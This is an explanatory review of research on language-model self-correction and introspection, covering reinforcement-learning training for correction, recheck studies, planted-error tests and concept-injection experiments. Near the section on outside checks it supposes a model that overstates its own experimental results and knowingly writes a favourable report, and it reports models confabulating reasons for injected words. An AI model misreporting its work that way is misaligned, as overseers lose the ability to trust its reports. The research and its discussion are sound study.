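Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 as 398 instead of 408 and uses the result in a longer calculation. Detecting the error means judging that something is wrong, locating it means identifying the multiplication as the faulty step, and correcting it means replacing 398 with 408 and redoing everything that depended on it. A model could do one of these without the others, for example by detecting that the final answer is too small but failing to locate the faulty step.

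An answer can also improve without any self-checking. A model that starts again may get the problem right without having noticed its first mistake. Or a calculator, a set of software tests or a proof checker may report the error, so the model only has to fix it. To control for starting again, researchers compare self-correction with the most common answer from an equal number of fresh attempts. To control for outside help, they give the model no hint about whether its first answer was right.

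### When checking gains nothing

Checking can do harm, because a model may change an answer that was right. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, and *f* the share of those that the check spoils. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers that the model detects, and *c* the share of detected errors that it corrects. Then

accuracy after checking = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)dc

The first term counts the right answers that survive the check, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model repairs.

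If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, *a* is 0.8. If *f* is 0.05, checking makes 4 of the 80 right answers wrong and leaves 76. If *d* is 0.5, the model detects 10 of its 20 errors, and if *c* is 0.4, it corrects 4 of those 10. It ends with 76 + 4 = 80 right answers, so its accuracy has not changed even though it detected half of its errors.

Checking helps only if *f* is smaller than (1 − a)dc/a. With the same *d* and *c*, a model that starts at 80 per cent accuracy must spoil less than 5 per cent of its right answers for checking to help. One that starts at 95 per cent must spoil less than about 1 per cent, because it has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to lose. A lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect errors, especially if the model was already accurate.

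### Reviews that made answers worse

By 2023, several groups had reported that language models improved their answers when asked to review them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. The model was therefore asked to revise only wrong answers, so the share of right answers it revised (*f*) was zero and the share of wrong answers it revised (*d*) was effectively one. On a multiple-choice question, a request to revise also ruled out the option the model had just chosen.

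The team then repeated the reviews without using the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

| Model and test | First answer | After one unaided review | After reviews guided by the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 89.7 |
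| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 85.5 |

GPT-3.5 did so badly on the common-sense questions partly because the wrong options often seemed relevant too. Asking it to look for problems may have been enough to push it towards one of those options. On the mathematics problems, it kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

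Huang and colleagues found two other flaws in earlier work. One method had several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. This debate got 83.0 per cent of the mathematics problems right using nine responses, but a vote among nine independent answers got 88.2 per cent. In another study, the request for a review contained useful instructions that the original prompt had left out. When the team put those instructions in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 per cent, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1 per cent.

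### Corrections without detection

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured error detection and error correction separately. The models tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat, were already old. Each model attempted 500 of the harder problems from a set of school mathematics questions. Li then gave each model its own wrong solutions, asking it in one test to judge whether they were correct and in another to correct them.

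| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected in one review | Corrected with a hint about location | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |

Claude corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected, so most of its corrections probably came from working through the problem again. The accuracy formula assumes that a model corrects only the errors it has detected, so multiplying a *d* from one test by a *c* from another can be misleading. Measuring *dc* directly, as the share of wrong answers that become right, is safer.

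GPT-3.5's detection rate is less impressive than it looks because Li tested only wrong answers. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100 per cent. The results after three rounds also leave out any right answers that the model would have changed to wrong ones during review.

Li argues that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors because the errors they still make are deeper, such as misreading the problem rather than making an arithmetic mistake. That is plausible, but DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could be from 6 to 35 per cent, a range that includes the other two models' rates. Li also states that hints about the location of the error hurt every model, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with hints and five without. The hints were the models' own guesses, and a wrong guess could easily mislead. A proper test of whether knowing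 the location helps would require hints that are known to be right.

A model can also fail to correct an error after someone else has detected it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent trick questions for a psychological test. In a well-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published question.

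Other language models judged the questions, and the original model then had to explain each failure and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 per cent. Since the judges detected the failures and the models left valid questions alone, the formula implies that the models corrected about 27 per cent of their failures. When a second attempt failed, it had the same kind of fault as the first about 85 per cent of the time, even though the model had explained the first failure.

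### What training changed

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes training models to correct their own answers. A model solves a problem, is told there might be an error, and answers again. The researchers first tried training on examples in which a right answer followed a wrong one. This didn't help much. The model learned to fix the mistakes in the examples, which an earlier version of it had made, but was worse at fixing its own new ones. It also tended to leave its first answer unchanged.

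Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar drawback. A model can earn the full reward by making its first answer as good as possible and then repeating it. The team's method, SCoRe, avoids this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and keeps the first close to what the untrained model would have written, so the model has to improve by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

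bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The bonus is α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 for repeating an answer.

The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. Kumar and colleagues report spoiled and fixed answers as shares of all problems. Dividing the spoiled share by the share of right first answers gives *f*, and dividing the fixed share by the share of wrong first answers gives *dc*.

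| Training | First accuracy | Right answers spoiled (f) | Wrong answers fixed (dc) | Second accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 41.4% |
| Examples of corrections | 52.4% | 6.9% | 11.3% | 54.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 2.3% | 14.5% | 64.4% |

Before training with SCoRe, the model's second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. The model had become better at distinguishing answers that needed changing from those that did not. If it had only become less likely to change its answers, it would have corrected fewer errors.

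Kumar and colleagues also trained an older Gemini model on programming problems, where most of the improvement came from fixing errors. The share of wrong programs it fixed rose from 17 to 32 per cent. On the mathematics problems, they compared correction with fresh attempts. A vote among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of those attempts for corrections instead raised it by 10.5 points, so the model was doing more than solving each problem again.

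SCoRe rewarded correction directly. A few months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that checking could develop without such a reward. The company trained a model called R1-Zero on problems whose answers software could verify, rewarding it for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and training made it more likely to produce solutions like those that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce ones like the rest. If checking led to right answers more often, training would make the model check more often too.

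During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its solutions became much longer, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment", after a solution in which the model broke off its algebra and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model then goes back to the original equation and squares both sides, as it had before. The published extract ends there and doesn't show the model finding a mistake.

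In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues investigated why this kind of training helps some models more than others. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion weights each started out equally poor at the game. After identical training, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama 30 per cent.

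Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already sometimes verified its results and backtracked, which means abandoning an approach that isn't working. Llama rarely did either. When the team trained Llama on examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Examples with wrong solutions worked just as well as examples with right ones, as long as they contained the behaviours. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens did not help. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time, so it cannot strengthen backtracking in a model that never does it.

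The number game Countdown makes checking unusually easy, because a player only has to compare a result with the target. It also shows why counting words such as "wait" is a poor way to measure checking. Early in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it still rejected wrong answers but did so without comment, trying one combination after another until it found one that worked.

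### Rechecks that only confirm

Once models began checking their own answers at length, researchers asked how often the checks changed anything. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split the chains of thought of four open reasoning models into steps and had GPT-5 label each step. They distinguished rethinks, in which the model tries a different approach, from rechecks, in which it verifies a result it already has. Between 85 and 95 per cent of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

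The models, which date from 2025 and include Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, also rechecked more on easier problems, where rechecking was presumably less necessary. The team built a system that compares each new recheck with a record of past ones and prompts the model to move on if similar rechecks rarely found errors. This shortened the output by up to 20 per cent without reducing accuracy, so many of the rechecks were unnecessary.

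But a check that confirms a step can still be a real check. Suppose a model rechecks 1,000 steps, of which 950 are right. A perfect checker would find all 50 errors and confirm 95 per cent of the steps. A checker that found half the errors would confirm 97.5 per cent, and one that approved everything would confirm 100 per cent. The share of steps confirmed differs by only 5 percentage points between a perfect checker and one that detects no errors. The result from Long and colleagues could therefore reflect excellent checking of work with few errors or poor checking of work with many.

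The 5 to 15 per cent of rechecks that find an error may also matter a great deal, because a single uncorrected slip can ruin a long calculation. At that rate, a solution with 20 rechecks would contain one to three corrections on average.

Checks on a complete answer are easier to assess, because researchers can compare the answers from before and after the check with the correct one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* for eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, treating everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90 per cent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection made up 17 to 48 per cent of the output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

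Kang and colleagues counted a reflection as confirmatory if it repeated the earlier answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. The category therefore mixes failures to correct an error with cases where the model was right to keep its answer. The small accuracy gains they found show that the models corrected few wrong answers, though some errors may have been beyond the models' ability to fix.

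The researchers also trained ordinary models on solutions with different amounts of reflection. Models trained on solutions with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than models trained on solutions cut off after the first. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from later corrections. Training on repeated checks apparently improved the models' problem solving more than their ability to catch their own mistakes.

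*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence against checking a finished answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers when it checked them, but only by changing their format. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning without adding anything.

The same team then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the text off at that answer and gave the model instructions and examples for a fuller kind of reflection, in which it had to look for the cause of a possible error, consider what would have happened if it had done something else, and adjust its approach. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers. They therefore had the ability to solve many of these problems, but their usual checks did not use it. Since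 every original answer in this test was wrong, the result doesn't show how many right answers the same instructions would turn into wrong ones, or how many of the 62 the models would have got right by starting again.

Starting a solution again can make a model's answer worse. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first full solution in a chain of thought with the alternative solutions that followed. On the 2025 AIME problems, excluding cases in which both solutions were right, Qwen3-32B went from right to wrong in 13 per cent of cases and from wrong to right in 7 per cent. The other four models tested also went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. Kang and colleagues found a small net gain, perhaps because they counted every later passage that reached an answer, including simple rechecks as well as new solutions.

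### Mistakes planted on purpose

If a model makes few errors, researchers can insert a mistake into its work and see whether it recovers. Because they know where the mistake is, they can measure directly whether the model detects it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained the question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 is 3". In the other, the wrong answer appeared as the model's own output, and the model could continue from there. If a model corrects the user but not itself, it must have the knowledge to fix the error. Tsui defines the blind spot as

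blind spot = 1 − (success on its own error / success on the user's error)

A model's blind spot is one minus the ratio of its accuracy when the error is its own to its accuracy when the error is the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 28 per cent of the time in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645.

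Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several standard collections of example conversations, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models typically contained dozens. A model that has rarely seen a writer correct a mistake partway through an answer may carry on as if the mistake were right, even when it could easily fix it.

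Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on small reasoning models. They began the chain of thought with a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the model continue. In one example, the chain of thought carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model's final answer was $18, which was correct. Three models based on DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct final answer after an uncorrected error in 55 to 78 per cent of the school mathematics problems, and visibly corrected the error in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B visibly corrected it in 43 per cent of these problems and 82 per cent of harder ones.

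The DeepSeek models almost never flagged an error with words such as "wait", but Phan and colleagues believe that the models detect errors silently, and they report a matching signal in the activations. The models also recovered from errors on newly written problems, so they had not just remembered the answers. They could still recover when the team hid the question, so they were not simply ignoring the chain of thought and solving the problem again. However, a model might correct an error without detecting it. After writing "3 + 4 = 6" in its chain of thought, it might write "3 + 4 = 7" in its final answer without registering the earlier mistake.

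A serious limitation of planted errors is that the model would probably not have made them itself. If a researcher inserts 3 + 4 = 6, the model can easily do the sum correctly. When it misreads a problem by itself, it is likely to misread it again while checking. Both teams found signs of this. When Phan and colleagues left the chains of thought alone, the 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5 per cent of the school problems and recovered from about one in nine of those (1.9 per cent of all the problems). When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of them. Tests with planted errors therefore show that a model can detect a mistake, but they probably overstate how many of its own mistakes it will catch.

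### Training a model to judge itself

If checks often fail because models have had little practice judging their own work, training on that task should help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested this on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They trained one version of each model with rewards for solving mathematics problems, and another with rewards only for judging whether its own solutions were right. Each batch of solutions to judge contained equal numbers of right and wrong ones, so a model could not do well by approving everything.

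| Model size | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to judge | Tokens per answer, solve | Tokens per answer, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as the others and wrote much less. One likely reason is that judging a solution often involves working out the answer, so it also trains the model to solve problems.

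Training a model to solve problems did not reliably make it better at judging solutions. On a separate set of solutions written by another model, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model judged 45.6 per cent correctly. Training it to solve problems left this almost unchanged, at 46.0 per cent, while training it to judge raised it to 62.3 per cent. In the 3-billion-parameter model, training to solve made judging worse. But the largest model judged nearly as well after training to solve (68.8 per cent) as after training to judge (69.5 per cent), so the difference may shrink as models grow.

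The team also planted errors in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had versions of the 7-billion-parameter model continue them. Compared with the untrained version, the one trained to judge recovered far more often, and the one trained to solve did only slightly better. This result addresses the concern that the shorter answers contained less checking. The model had apparently dropped checks that did nothing and kept, or gained, the ability to recover from a mistake.

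These results weaken the case that language models only sound as if they are checking their answers. R1 and QwQ learned to check as a by-product of training to get answers right, and most of their checks on finished answers were useless. Models rewarded for accurate verdicts gave verdicts that were of some use. However, the experiment covers only small models and mathematics, where software can grade each verdict during training.

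### Checks from outside the model

In current research, much of the checking happens outside the model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The model could solve open problems but had missed one of the simplest kinds of mathematical mistake.

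In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean is stricter than a set of test cases because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the theorem they meant to prove, but they don't have to trust the model's own judgment of its proof.

If the proof checker Lean accepts a model's proof, that is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show much about whether the model can check its own work. When Lean rejects a faulty proof, it has already detected the error and usually narrowed down its location, so the model only has to correct it. To measure how well the model detects errors itself, researchers could ask it, before running Lean, to predict which of its proofs will be accepted.

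Outside checks can be wrong. Suppose a model solves a difficult physics problem correctly, but the human solution used to mark it contains a mistake. That mistake would distort every term in the accuracy formula. The model would seem to have missed an error if it kept its answer, and to have corrected itself if it changed its answer to match the faulty solution.

Even with perfect marking, self-checking can add very little to the accuracy of a model that is already right 98 per cent of the time. If such a model could fix a fifth of its errors, it would have to spoil fewer than one in 200 of its right answers to improve its overall accuracy. To study how strong models check themselves, researchers therefore need harder problems, or planted errors subtle enough that the model could have made them itself.

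Open-ended research provides harder problems, but they often have no known answer to grade a model's work against. For example, a model might run its own experiments and then overstate the results in its write-up.

Such a model would have the evidence it needed to correct its claims. It might not notice that they were exaggerated, or it might notice and still write a favourable report. Researchers could test whether the model can detect the exaggeration by giving the write-up and the data to a fresh copy of it, presented as someone else's work. If the copy finds the exaggeration, the model can detect it but either misses it or leaves it uncorrected in its own work.

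## Knowing one's own internal states

A model can check its own writing just by reading it, as an editor checks a stranger's work, so catching its own mistakes doesn't show that it monitors its internal states. A fresh copy of the model could find an exaggeration only by reading the text. The model that wrote the text may have more to go on, such as an internal signal that it was unsure of a particular line. Using that signal would be self-monitoring, of which Dehaene and Naccache saw only preliminary signs.

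Researchers look for self-monitoring by testing whether a model's activations carry a signal that its answer is right, and by changing an internal state and asking the model to report it. They have no agreed human standard for comparison. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some scholars closely link introspection, or awareness of one's own thought processes, to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

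### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent should be right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
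| 50% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers at each level:

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.07

A model can have a low error even if its confidence scores don help identify its wrong answers. The model in the table got 77 answers right and 23 wrong, so it could have reduced its error to zero by reporting 77 per cent confidence every time. Researchers therefore also use AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.67 for this model and 0.5 for one that always reports 77 per cent.

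In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models were reasonably well calibrated on questions that listed the possible answers in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer. A model could do both without monitoring itself, for example by learning from experience that it tends to get questions about obscure rivers wrong. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives a related example from circuit tracing, where the mechanism that detects whether a name is familiar seems to work separately from the ones that retrieve facts about it. A model could therefore judge that it knows an answer without examining what it has retrieved.

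### A signal that the answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked in the activations of six open reasoning models for information about whether their answers were correct. The researchers collected chains of thought on three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles, and split each chain where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. Another model extracted the answer from each piece and marked it right or wrong. The researchers then trained a small probe to predict the mark from the top layer's activation at the end of the piece.

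The probes' AUC was mostly above 0.7 and exceeded 0.9 for the largest Qwen-based model on AIME competition problems. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. A probe on an ordinary Llama model did much worse than one on a reasoning model built from it, so training on long chains of thought may strengthen the signal.

The signal is less general than the paper's title suggests. For a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, a probe trained on school mathematics had an AUC of 0.80 on competition problems but only 0.56 on logic puzzles, barely above chance. If the model had a single internal signal for correctness, the probe should have done better on the logic puzzles.

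A tenth of the way through a piece, before the model had written its answer, a probe on the same model predicted with 65 per cent accuracy whether the answer would be right. Accuracy rose to 79 per cent by the end of the piece, but about 77 per cent of the model's answers to these problems were right, so calling every answer right would have been nearly as accurate. The AUC of 0.84 at the end of a piece is better evidence. The early signal, like those about tool use, might only reflect how hard the question is.

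To find out whether the model acted on the signal, the team stopped it as soon as the probe's score for an answer passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6 per cent and the model wrote 19 per cent fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it wrote 24 per cent fewer, but accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. At a similar length, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5 per cent accuracy, against 87.4 per cent with the probe. The model evidently kept working after its activations already indicated that it was right, which fits the finding that most rechecks only confirm an earlier result.

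But the probe had an advantage over the model because it was trained on thousands of marked answers. It also read activations from the top layer, which no later layer can use, so they directly affect only the choice of the next token. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether altering the signal changed how much the model checked, so their evidence meets only the information condition for a representation.

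### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested reports of internal states by creating a state whose content he knew. The experiment, called concept injection, works as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record the activation just before it replies. Subtract the average activation for other words. The result is a vector, v, for bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
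3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, change the activation h at one layer to h + αv, where α sets the strength.
4. Repeat without the vector. These control trials show how often the model reports a thought that isn't there.

The bread vector also pushes the model to write about bread. After a few sentences, the model could infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Up to that report, the text is the same in injection and control trials, so any difference in the reports must come from the activations.

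The wording of the question matters for a similar reason. If Lindsey had only asked what the model was thinking about, it might have begun "I am thinking about", and the vector would have supplied "bread" without the model first registering anything about its state. To say whether a thought is present, the model has to convert the vector's effect into a "yes", a word unrelated to bread.

Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. Other Claude models succeeded less often. None of the publicly released models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials. Injecting the vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" didn't produce more "yes" replies, so the vectors were not simply making "yes" more likely. Random vectors worked in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much greater strength.

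The model did much better when told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary self-checking. He asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations from before the inserted word, the model more often said it had meant it, and made up a reason. Injecting the vector during the follow-up question did not have this effect. The text was the same each time, so the model was also using a record of its earlier processing.

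### Detection without identification

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated concept injection on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Both models detected many injections but usually failed to name the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partly identified the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

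The correct names may come from the injection itself rather than from recognition, since a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread". Two further tests on Qwen support this. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen still detected the injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injections were in the later layers. Its wrong guesses also came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer, so the vector seems to take time to displace "apple".

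Part of the detection rate comes from a tendency to say yes to odd questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At a layer where this didn't happen, it still answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than that, so a bias towards yes cannot explain the whole effect at that layer. However, Lindsey's control questions would have missed much of the bias.

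Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, detects injected vectors. Some features in its upper layers, which the team calls gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. An injected vector activates many features in the layers just above it, and these suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "Yes". When the team reset 200 gates to their normal level during injections, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When it set the gates to the values they take during injections in trials without one, the model reported an injection up to 25 per cent of the time. Naming the concept depended on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

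The gates work properly only after a particular kind of training. The base model reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers published versions from every stage of training, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of replies, one better than the other. Some of this later training also seems to hide the ability. Gemma detected far more weak injections when the team removed a direction in its activations that leads it to refuse requests, perhaps because developers teach models to deny having thoughts.

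The table's Claude figure is from Lindsey, its Qwen and Llama figures are from Lederman and Mahowald, and its Gemma figures are from Macar's team.

| Model | Detected | Detected and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 54% | up to 14% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 32% | up to 13% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, weak injection | 11% | 5% | 0% |
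| The same, refusal direction removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | 40–42% | – | 42% |

The rows are not a ranking, since the teams used different layers, strengths and concepts. Some of the zero false-alarm rates are also less certain than they look. Qwen had only 30 control trials, and a model with a true false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would have about a 4 per cent chance of producing no false alarms in that many trials.

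### A signal missing from the answer

A model may also carry information about an injection that doesn't appear in its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only through the activations stored from that part. The text was fixed in advance, so the model's own writing couldn't provide clues.

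At first the experiment seemed to fail, because injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the team added a document explaining how a model might gain access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal that peaked at about layer 60 of 64 and faded before the output. A low detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has no information about its state.

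The effect of the prompt is hard to explain. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate, and Qwen did best, at 84 per cent accuracy, when the document was meaningless filler and the prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient. The vague question may be easier because the injected concept is prominent in the activations, and a model could report that without recognising that anyone had interfered.

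The team also used the logit lens to see which of nine concepts Qwen would choose from a numbered list. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits. With the best prompt, the readings gave 1.66 bits, and Qwen identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". This looks like evidence against Lederman and Mahowald, who think models detect an injection without detecting its content. They reply that an injection's effects can persist without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree. The readings were most informative under a prompt for which detection was no better than chance.

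### Injected thoughts and strange prompts

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on something that the input alone doesn't reveal, which they call privileged access. It must also come from a representation *of* an internal state, such as "my normal processing was disturbed", and not just from the state itself. A model that judges a film review to be negative is using its activations, but few people would call that introspection.

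Some apparent successes fail the first condition. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama example sentences with labels calculated from its own activations, and found that it could predict the labels of new sentences. Singh's team showed that a simple classifier with access only to the input words did as well or better. They also used randomly shuffled data to train the probe that supplied the labels, so the labels still described the activations but no longer matched any obvious property of the sentences. Llama's accuracy then dropped close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

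Concept injection meets the first condition because the text is identical in trials with and without an injection. But in Lindsey's design, the injection trials are also the only ones in which anything is unusual. Singh's team added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and the researchers did not alter its activations. A model that detects only that something is unusual should respond to both the prompt and the injection, while a model that can detect interference with its activations should respond only to the injection.

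Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. This was not unreasonable, since their only options at that stage were an injection or nothing. When the team added a manipulated prompt as a third option, Llama performed close to chance and favoured "injection" whatever had happened, while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly found that their model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that researchers had retrained its weights.

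Lindsey found some evidence to the contrary. When he injected a concept while Claude read an unrelated sentence, the model could repeat the sentence or name the concept, depending on which he asked for. Claude therefore didn't confuse the concept with the text. But this doesn't show that Claude knew where the concept came from, because an impulse to say the word may be enough to name it.

The general alarm is the better explanation for the open models, and it also fits the many wrong guesses of "apple". Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they add that passing their three-way test wouldn't prove that models have it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain size would detect injections reliably. It would monitor itself only in the broad sense of using information about an internal state, as a kettle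 does when it switches itself off. Lindsey doesn't claim to have directly demonstrated that a model represents its own state, and he suggests that his results may come from several narrow mechanisms instead of one general ability.

### How Claude says it adds

Models may be worse at describing their normal work than at reporting an injected concept, which is an artificial disturbance. In the circuit-tracing study that included the Dallas-to-Austin example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results combine to give 95.

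When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method does give 95, but Claude's circuits had not used it. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing sums to predict the answers.

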